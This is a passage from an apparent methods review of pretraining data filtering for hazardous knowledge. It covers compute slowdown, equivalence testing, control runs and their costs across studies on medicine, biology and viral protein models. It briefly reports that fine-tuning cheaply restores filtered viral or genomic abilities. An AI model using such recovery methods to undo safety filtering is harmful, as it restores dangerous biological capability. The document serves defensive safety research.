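For the Wikipedia experiment, they plotted each run as a line, with a point for every saved copy of the model. One axis shows loss on biology and the other shows loss on the remaining subjects, or general loss. At any given general loss, their method had a higher biology loss than either the weak or the strict filter. It also needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general loss. A second chart, which replaced general loss with loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment, showed the same ordering. This is a harder test, because removing biology also hurts these related subjects.

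They also checked whether the higher loss came from only a few tokens, because a few tokens to which a model gives almost no probability can raise the average loss a great deal. The token-level losses were higher across biology text generally, not only on a few extreme tokens.

### Compute slowdown

A capability-matched comparison gives one hazard score at one level of general ability. Compute slowdown is instead calculated for each subject, as the filtered model's training compute divided by the training compute at which an unfiltered model does equally badly on that subject.

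1. The developer trains unfiltered models with several different amounts of compute and measures each one's loss on the subject.
2. They plot loss against compute with both axes logarithmic. The points usually lie close to a straight line.
3. They measure the filtered model's loss on the same subject and find the compute at which the line reaches that loss.
4. They divide the compute that the filtered model used by this smaller amount.

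If the unfiltered line follows loss = *k* × compute^(−α), with *k* and α constant, the slowdown works out as

slowdown = (filtered loss / unfiltered loss)^(1/α)

where both losses are for models trained with the same compute. For general decline, the slowdown would be of similar size on every subject. A well-targeted filter gives a large slowdown on the target and a value close to 1 everywhere else. One number for the target says nothing about which of these has happened.

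Slowdowns look dramatic because α is small. With α = 0.05, for example, a loss 10% above the unfiltered model's gives a slowdown of 6.7, and a loss 56% above it gives about 7,000. A small α also magnifies errors, so a 1% error in the ratio of the losses changes the slowdown by about 22%. The difference between slowdowns of 6,000 and 7,000 therefore means little, though both are meaningfully larger than 30.

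### Removing medicine

Rathi and Radford used this measure in their experiments on filtering out medicine. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, with the number of training tokens proportional to model size. At each size they trained one model on unfiltered data, one without the documents that a classifier marked as medical, and two with token-level filtering, one using loss masking and the other removal.

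One study of pretraining data filtering measured medical loss on PubMed articles, biology loss on bioRxiv papers, and general loss on papers from arXiv and PhilPapers. For the largest models, the compute slowdown on medicine was about 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size, because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than filtered ones as compute increased. A slowdown figure is therefore meaningful only alongside the size of the model.

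The slowdowns are easier to picture as model sizes. When tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. A 30-fold slowdown puts the document-filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model level with an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, well within the range of sizes trained. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series has 61 million and would have used only about 900 times less compute than the largest, so the 7,000 figure seems to come from extending the unfiltered line past its last measured point. The exact figure is uncertain, but it does mean that the filtered model with this slowdown predicted medical text worse than the smallest unfiltered model did.

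Rathi and Radford also point out that loss makes token filtering look more effective than it is. The filtered model is never trained to predict medical words, so it may give them a low probability even where it could have worked out the answer. Loss can also be high when a model still has the knowledge. They applied an unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, to unfiltered models, and the loss on medical text rose to about 10.7. That is about three times the loss of the token-removal model and close to the 11.5 that uniform guessing over a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens would give. A few steps of training on medical text then reduced the loss steeply, whereas the filtered models improved gradually.

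The multiple-choice results therefore matter as much as the slowdown, since the model only has to choose a letter. The researchers first trained the largest models on about 122,000 general multiple-choice questions, so that unfamiliarity with the format would not hide what the models knew. All the filtered models then scored near chance on two medical exams, one Indian and one American.

The models also wrote answers to health questions, which a language model judged. It rated the token-filtered models' answers correct 10 times less often than the unfiltered model's according to the paper's text, and up to 20 times less often according to a caption. One filtered model began an answer with "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". On general instructions unrelated to medicine, the judge found only a very slight decline, though in a single run. Targeted ignorance should produce this pattern, since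 a model that had become bad at writing would also have done badly on the general instructions.

In another experiment, researchers fitted simple classifiers to the internal activity of 61-million-parameter models to see what distinctions the models had learned. Models trained with token filtering could tell medical documents from non-medical ones about as well as the unfiltered model, but were much worse at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. They had evidently kept the ability to recognise the subject but lost detail within it.

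#### The cost to biology

The 7,000 figure should be compared with the same measurement for subjects the filter was meant to leave intact. Rathi and Radford chart that measurement but don't give a number for it in the text. On the multiple-choice tests they report "no noticeable degradation" outside medicine, although the caption to the same results describes a slight drop in biology with token filtering and none in other sciences or the humanities.

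A more informative comparison used 521-million-parameter models, with both kinds of filter set to remove between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same medical loss, the token filter always left a lower biology loss than the document filter. This reverses the capability-matched comparison by holding damage to the target (medicine) equal and comparing damage to the neighbouring field (biology). Document filtering does more damage to biology because it removes every harmless sentence in a document it flags.

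More aggressive filters also hurt general performance, but in a series of models with up to 521 million parameters, the larger ones made up some of that loss by learning from the remaining text. The researchers argue that a sufficiently large model could tolerate a crude filter that removes nearly all of the medical text along with much other text. If so, a filter can reduce general performance much more in a pilot model than in the larger final one.

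Their definition of medicine included virology, immunology, human physiology and medical genetics, which are also part of biology. They then removed medical documents and medical tokens from the biology test text, so the test measures the parts of biology furthest from medicine, and ignorance of the overlapping fields counts as successful removal. This is defensible when the target is medicine, but a small biology loss can't show that the filter left physiology intact.

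### "No significant drop" and equivalence

Many filtering studies report that neighbouring or general scores did not fall significantly, as Chen and colleagues did for chemistry and biology. This does not show that nothing fell, though readers often take it that way. A drop counts as significant only if the data would be surprising had there been no drop, and data from a small or noisy test will rarely meet that standard, even when scores did fall.

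Suppose filtering lowers a model's true biology accuracy from 60% to 55%, and the developer has 400 biology questions. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A drop of 5 points is about 1.4 standard errors, and a result needs about 2 to count as significant at the usual 5% level. The developer would therefore find no significant drop about 70% of the time.

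In the invented example, the filtered model scored 58% and the unfiltered model 60%. With 400 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a gain of about 5 points to a loss of about 9. The drop isn't statistically significant, but the unfiltered model scored only 35 points above chance, so we can't rule out that filtering removed a quarter of the model's above-chance biology score.

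An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof.

1. Before looking at the scores, the developer chooses a margin, the largest difference they would be content to ignore. Say it is 3 points.
2. They test the claim that the filtered model is worse by 3 points or more, and separately the claim that it is better by 3 points or more.
3. Only if the data reject both claims do they say that the two models are equivalent within the margin.

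At the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval for the fall from 60 to 58 runs from about −4 to +8 points, so the developer can't claim equivalence. A small sample now counts against the developer, whereas it helped them with an ordinary significance test.

If two models both have a true accuracy of 60%, a developer needs about 4,600 questions for an 80% chance of passing the test with a 3-point margin, assuming that the models' errors are unrelated. In practice, two similar models tend to get the same questions right, so comparing them question by question reduces the number needed. Comparing loss reduces it much further, because loss is measured on every token instead of scoring each question right or wrong.

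An equivalence test can only rule out differences larger than its margin, so the margin has to suit the measure. By an earlier estimate, losing a fifth of a 550-billion-token run raises loss by about 0.009 nats. An equivalence test on average loss with a margin of 0.02 nats would therefore pass a text model that had lost that much training. The margin should be small compared with both the hazard effect and the smallest general decline that would matter to the developer.

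### Removing viruses from protein models

Maiwald and colleagues ran an equivalence test in their October 2026 study of protein models. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which researchers write as strings of letters, and the models learn to predict hidden letters in these strings. A model that does this well can also estimate how a mutation will affect a protein, which helps in making vaccines and could help in making a virus more dangerous.

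They built four filtered versions of a public database of 49.9 million representative protein sequences, each removing everything the previous one did and more. The narrowest filter removed proteins from virus families that infect humans (0.11% of the sequences). The second removed proteins from all virus families that infect plants, animals or other complex organisms (0.26%), and the third removed all viral proteins (0.88%). The broadest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble a viral one, for a total of 4.8%.

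The models had 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million or 3 billion parameters, and only the two broadest filters were used at the largest size. Every model trained for 150,000 steps, or about 315 billion tokens.

#### Damage to viral and non-viral proteins

The table gives the effects of removing all viruses at each size, plus the further effect of the broadest filter. The mutation column compares each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements on 31 viral datasets, using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

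| Parameters | Rise in viral loss, all viruses removed | Further rise, viral look-alikes also removed | Change in viral mutation score, all viruses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

The filtered model's loss on 3,000 held-out non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's, and the two passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.02 (*p* < 3 × 10⁻¹²). That margin is about a ninth of the filter's effect on viral proteins at 3 billion parameters, so it is small enough to distinguish targeted ignorance from general decline. Because the general scores match, the unfiltered model can serve as the capability-matched comparison without training a weaker one.

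The trend with model size also points to targeted ignorance. From the smallest model to the largest, the viral mutation score improved by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071, or 36% as much, for models trained without viral data. On 186 non-viral datasets, the improvements were 0.232 and 0.231. General decline would have reduced the filtered models' improvement there too.

On a third task, predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, the researchers tested 1,403 viral proteins and 1,403 non-viral ones, matched for length and for the size of the complex the protein forms. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viruses from the training data lowered precision by 2.8 percentage points on the viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 points on the others. Matching the test proteins is good practice because it keeps a difference in length from being mistaken for a difference between viral and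 non-viral proteins.

The equivalence test accounts for chance variation across the 3,000 proteins but not between training runs, because the researchers trained each model only once. The result shows that these particular pairs of models perform alike on proteins of this kind, but how much two runs of the same recipe would differ is unknown. The researchers name the single run as a limitation, mainly for comparisons between model sizes.

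The 3,000 proteins are also a random draw from all non-viral life, which makes them closer to a far-domain test than a near-domain one. A near-domain test would use non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, and the researchers did not report a separate score for those. The closest substitute is the virus families that the narrower filters left in. At 650 million parameters, performance on these families hardly changed, and the larger apparent falls were in families with few test sequences. The model did well on a family only if it had seen that family's proteins in training, and seeing other viruses helped little.

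#### One family of viruses

An average over all viruses hides large differences between families. When all viruses were removed, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the rise in viral loss at 3 billion parameters, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. The mutation prediction score fell by 0.342 across the six retrovirus datasets, and retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any fall.

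Those six datasets account for just over half of the total fall across all 31 (6 × 0.342 = 2.05, against 31 × 0.124 = 3.84). About another quarter comes from three datasets on flaviviruses, the family that includes dengue and Zika, but three are too few to rule out chance. On the nine datasets for the influenza family, the fall was 0.018, which is close to zero.

This is probably because the unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best. Their loss on that family was 1.05 nats at 3 billion parameters, compared with 1.64 for the next best family. Across families, the better the unfiltered model's predictions were, the more filtering worsened them. The fall of 0.124 is real, but it doesn't show that filtering gives that much protection against every dangerous virus. For influenza, the study shows only that the unfiltered models had little predictive ability for filtering to remove.

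#### Control arms in the appendices

The paper and its appendices include neither a random-removal control nor a matched benign-removal control. Because at most 4.8% of the sequences were removed and the runs were of equal length, a random-removal control would have been useful mainly for measuring chance variation between runs.

The lack of a matched control is the more serious gap, as the results for the broadest filter show. That filter removed about 1.9 million non-viral sequences on top of the 435,000 viral ones, and at 3 billion parameters this raised the viral loss by a further 0.086 nats, a third of the total rise of 0.259. Because the broadest filter removes everything the all-virus filter does, the difference between the two models measures the effect of an additional removal, unlike the last step of the four-model sum. But the effect might have been larger or smaller if the non-viral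 sequences had been removed first.

Harmless relatives therefore seem to help a large model with viral proteins once the viruses are gone. The missing control is a model trained with the viruses but without the 1.9 million relatives. If it did nearly as well on viral proteins as the unfiltered model, the relatives would matter only as a substitute for the viruses. Some of the relatives may themselves come from viruses. Animal genomes contain many remnants of ancient retroviruses, and the filter would count these as non-viral because it labels each sequence by the species it came from.

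The researchers also checked whether the viral deficit came only from missing data by continuing to train the filtered models on the viral sequences. Even the largest model recovered with less than $80 of computing. They then gave the unfiltered model and the recovered 3-billion-parameter model the same further training on laboratory measurements, and the two ended within 0.001 on viral mutation prediction and 0.005 on non-viral. However, at 650 million parameters, the recovery training raised the non-viral loss by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, more than the filtering had.

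In one experiment, how much a filtered model seemed to recover depended on which model it was compared with. Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model further on laboratory data from non-viral proteins only, and its viral mutation score rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model as it stood before any extra training. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, and the gap between the two further-trained models was 0.091, only about 22% smaller than the original 0.116. Most of the apparent recovery was therefore general improvement at the task rather than regained knowledge of viruses.

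## Which control runs to train when compute is limited

Most of the controls described so far each require a full pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues measured theirs at about 15,600 Nvidia H100-hours, or five days on 128 chips. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume for the same chip, one run costs about $62,000. Few developers will train every control at that price, so they should decide what they want to claim and train the runs that would support it.

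### Matching runs to claims

| Claim | What the developer needs | Extra pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows less about the hazard | An unfiltered model with the same budget and the same tests | 1 |
| Nothing else was lost | Near-domain and far-domain scores, with a margin set in advance | 0 |
| Fewer tokens did not cause the fall | A random-removal control, if the filtered run was shorter or repeated some text | 1 |
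| The hazardous text itself was responsible | A matched benign-removal control | 1 |

No test can support the second claim as worded. A developer can say at most that no measured score fell by more than the margin, and readers should expect to see the margin and the list of tests.

A sensible order is as follows.

1. Train the unfiltered model, and save copies of it throughout the run in case a capability-matched comparison is needed.
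2. Improve the near-domain tests. This takes no pretraining at all, and a few thousand questions on the harmless subjects closest to the hazard will do more for the second claim than another model would.
3. Train the matched benign-removal control.
4. Train the random-removal control, which is a second unfiltered run if the developer backfilled from the original pool.
5. Repeat the runs, and add a model trained with a broad filter.

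Developers should usually train the matched-removal control before the random-removal one, because losing harmless background material is a more plausible explanation for a filtered model's weaker performance than losing tokens. Scaling laws suggest that losing a tenth of a long run has little effect on average loss, and training every model on the same number of tokens removes most of that concern anyway. No formula predicts how much a model loses when biology reviews are removed from its training data. For a small model with a shortened run, the lost tokens matter more, so the developer should train the random-removal control first.

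### Two, four and eight runs

The table uses the run length of O'Brien and colleagues, 550 billion tokens, and assumes equal token budgets.

| Runs | Models | Tokens | H100-hours | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unfiltered, filtered | 1.1 trillion | 31,000 | $125,000 |
| 4 | The same two, matched control, random-removal control | 2.2 trillion | 63,000 | $250,000 |
| 8 | Two each of unfiltered, filtered, matched control, broad filter | 4.4 trillion | 125,000 | $500,000 |

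O'Brien and colleagues paid for all their pretraining with a $476,000 contract. Shortening the runs instead of replacing the removed tokens saves little compute. If three of the four models lose 8.4% of their tokens, the four-run total falls only from 2.2 trillion to about 2.06 trillion tokens.

With two runs, the developer can support the first claim, and also the second if the tests are good. They can't measure chance variation beyond the sampling error of the test.

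Four runs address all four claims, but with only one model of each kind. If the random-removal control is in effect a second unfiltered run, the developer can compare the two to estimate how much scores vary between runs, although two scores give a very poor estimate. If they were 49.5% and 50.5%, the filtered model would have to score 11 points below their average before the developer could rule out luck by the usual test. A good filter may well lower the score that much, but the 3-point effect of a matched control would be too small to distinguish from luck.

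With eight runs, the developer can pool the variation within the four pairs to estimate the standard deviation. If the estimate is one point, a difference of about 3 points between two pairs is enough to distinguish them. The four kinds of model also cover every combination of keeping or removing hazardous text and keeping or removing its neighbours, so the developer can estimate how the two removals interact. If the developer shortens the runs, two random-removal controls should replace the two broad-filter models.

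### Smaller models and shorter runs

Running the controls on smaller models saves the most compute. A model with a quarter of the parameters, trained on a quarter of the tokens, takes a sixteenth of the compute. The developer could train the main pair at full size and all eight models at quarter size (about 1.7 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens each) using the compute of two and a half full runs. Rathi and Radford similarly compared filter settings at 521 million parameters, where a run takes about a twelfth of the compute of their largest.

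Controls run only on small models can miss effects that appear in larger ones. In the protein study, removing the non-viral relatives of viral proteins had a detectable effect on viral loss only in models with at least 150 million parameters. With a matched control on a smaller model, developers would probably have concluded that the relatives don't matter. Developers should therefore run the controls at two or more sizes and check whether the gaps widen with size. They should also train the small unfiltered model first, and stop if it scores near chance.

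Maiwald and colleagues could have made this trade. They trained 23 models, and by a rough count the three with 3 billion parameters took about two thirds of the compute. The compute for one more model of that size would have been enough to train four more with 650 million parameters, such as two matched controls and two repeats. The effect of the relatives was already clear at 650 million parameters.

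Shortening every run is a less attractive way to save compute. Maiwald and colleagues also tested copies of their 650-million-parameter models saved during training. A sixth of the way through, the broadest filter had raised viral loss by 0.058 nats and non-viral loss by 0.005. By the end, the increases were 0.147 and 0.002. Stopping at the earlier point would have made the filter look less effective and slightly more harmful than it was.

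### Branching from a shared checkpoint

Two models that differ only in the last stage of training can share the earlier stages. O'Brien and colleagues released six finished models with different filtering and four checkpoints saved after the first 500 billion tokens. The six appear to branch from these four, which would reduce the total training from 3.3 trillion tokens to 2.3 trillion.

A developer could go further and branch four models from one unfiltered checkpoint, applying the filter and the controls only to the last 50 billion tokens. This would take 700 billion tokens of training instead of 2.2 trillion. But the shared checkpoint would already have learned most of the hazardous subject, so all four models would probably score about the same.

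Branching works better from a checkpoint that has seen neither the hazardous text nor its harmless neighbours. In the last training stage, the developer adds nothing to the first branch, harmless neighbours to the second, hazardous text to the third and both to the fourth. The public strong-filter and weak-filter models already serve as the first two branches, because they differ only in the last stage, where the weak-filter model received extra harmless biology text. An outside group would need to train only the other two branches, which takes about 100 billion tokens in total, less than a fifth of a full run.

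This design measures what a model learns from a text that appears late in training and at high concentration, but the developer wants to know what the model would have learned if the text had appeared throughout training. The branches also start from identical parameters, so the differences between them understate how much complete runs vary.

### Using released models

A group that reuses a published pair of models gets the two-run design without training either model. Adding controls takes more than the weights, because outsiders can't fully reproduce training without the datasets and the code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. O'Brien and colleagues published both, so another group could train the two missing controls on a total of 1.1 trillion tokens. Repeating the filtering for the matched control would add 1.5 days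 on 80 H100s, about a fifth of the chip time of a training run. Most of the released models come with intermediate checkpoints, which allow a rough capability-matched comparison.

The group should train its own unfiltered model rather than compare its filtered model with someone else's unfiltered one. Maiwald and colleagues copied the design of ESM-2, a public protein model, but trained for 150,000 steps instead of 500,000. At 3 billion parameters, their unfiltered model's loss on non-viral proteins was 0.125 nats higher than ESM-2's. If they had used ESM-2 as the unfiltered model, filtering would have seemed to do serious general damage, although it did almost none.

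The cheapest check is to fine-tune the filtered model on harmless text about the same topic and see whether the hazard score recovers. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks, which used 305 million tokens, costs about $50. If the score rose clearly more than the unfiltered model's did after the same training, that would suggest missing background knowledge had held it down. No rise would be only weak evidence against this, because the filter may have removed billions of tokens of such text. O'Brien and colleagues saw no gain on the hazard tests after fine-tuning their models on Wikipedia articles, but those articles were not limited to the hazardous topic.

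### What the published studies trained

The table covers the four filtering studies with the most detail on these points. "Not reported" means neither the paper nor its appendices describe such a model. "Not in main experiments" means the main experiments don't include one, though the appendices may describe one.

| Study | Unfiltered | Equal budget | Near-domain test | Random removal | Matched benign removal | Capability-matched |
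|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Yes | 550 billion tokens each, some repeated | School and college biology | Not in main experiments | Not in main experiments | Not in main experiments |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Equal number of examples | Chemistry and biology questions | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Rathi and Radford | Yes, at each size | Tokens set by model size | Biology papers | Not in main experiments | Not in main experiments | Compute slowdown |
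| Maiwald and colleagues | Yes, at each size | 315 billion tokens each | No separate score for proteins close to viral ones | Not reported | Not reported | Not needed, as non-viral loss matched |

All four include an unfiltered model, but many filtered models in use have no unfiltered counterpart. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. Other researchers later improved some of its dangerous abilities by training it on the missing genomes. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so nobody can say how much of the protection this training undid. Without an unfiltered model, a reader can conclude only that the filtered model scores low.

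If the training budgets differ, the reader should treat the reported fall as the combined effect of filtering and shorter training, and check the size of the run to judge how much that matters. With a token-level filter, a model that reads the same number of tokens but does not learn to predict the hidden ones has still trained on fewer predictions.

Without a near-domain score, we can't tell how much a filter hurts honest users, even when the general scores are good. The protein study lacks this score.

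The missing random-removal controls matter least. Three of the four studies kept the training budget equal or nearly equal across runs, so in those studies the control would mainly have let readers estimate how much results vary by chance. Chance is a more plausible explanation for the small drop that Chen and colleagues report than for the large drop on O'Brien and colleagues' cloze test.

Without a matched control, the reader can conclude that the filter lowered the hazard score, but not that removing the hazardous text caused the drop. For now this limit applies to all four studies. A missing capability-matched comparison is a problem only if the filtered model also did worse in the far domain.

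### Whether the extra controls are worth their cost

On EleutherAI's blog, O'Brien and colleagues make a good case for training only a filtered and an unfiltered model. Their models shared every setting except the data, which they say lets them make causal claims about filtering. The blocklist removed about a tenth of the training data with little harm to scores on most general tests, and they think developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. A developer who skips further controls can also use the compute to train a larger model or try a better filter.

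They are right about the filter as a whole. A developer deciding whether to use a blocklist needs to know its effects, including those of its mistakes, and the pair shows this. Their argument against a random-removal control is also convincing when the budgets are equal and the filter removes only a small share of the data.

The argument for skipping a control when general scores hold steady is weaker for the matched control, partly because those scores are so broad. A fall in one or two subjects hardly changes the MMLU average, and O'Brien and colleagues dilute the effect further by averaging MMLU with three tests of reading and common sense. If a filter erased a model's knowledge of virology and its virology score fell from 60% to 25%, the combined score would drop by only 0.15 points, which nobody would notice. With their weak filter, the combined score rose by 1.8 points, nearly all of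 it from one reading test.

They charted school and college biology separately, which is the right remedy. But those two subjects together probably contain only about 500 questions, too few to detect a 5-point fall reliably, and they don't cover virology or medical genetics, where a biology filter is most likely to do damage. A larger near-domain test would answer much of this objection without another training run.

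The cause of the low score also affects how long the protection lasts. O'Brien and colleagues expect that attackers who want to restore the knowledge will struggle to find good hazardous text to train on. They need that text only if the model lacks hazardous knowledge. If it mostly lacks harmless background knowledge, they can use ordinary textbooks. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a closed model later but can't reverse an open release, so the cause should be identified before release.

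Developers can reasonably skip the matched-removal control if they report only what the filter did, use equal training budgets, and have a large near-domain test. They should train it, even if only at a smaller size, if they claim that the model specifically lacks hazardous knowledge or want to know whether a more precise filter would work as well.

### What reviewers say is still unknown

In their review of open technical problems for open-weight models, Casper and colleagues ask whether filtering one domain can have substantial unintended effects on abilities in another, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text that a filter lets through. No theory predicts either, and they think the most useful evidence will come from realistic changes to the training data of frontier models. The experiments described here used much smaller models.

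They are also unsure whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. If so, developers will then have to remove more harmless text. The extra controls look unnecessary today because filters remove only a small share of the data, but that share may grow.

Cybersecurity may be harder still. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely intertwined with useful ones, and give attacking and defending computer systems as their example. The matched control has the same problem. A description of a software flaw helps both the attacker and the person fixing it, so a developer may not find enough on-topic, clearly harmless text to build the control.

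O'Brien and colleagues warn that their filters removed enough data that the models may behave in unpredictable ways that standard benchmarks don't cover. A control run can't reveal a side effect that no test measures, because the developer would have no scores to compare.
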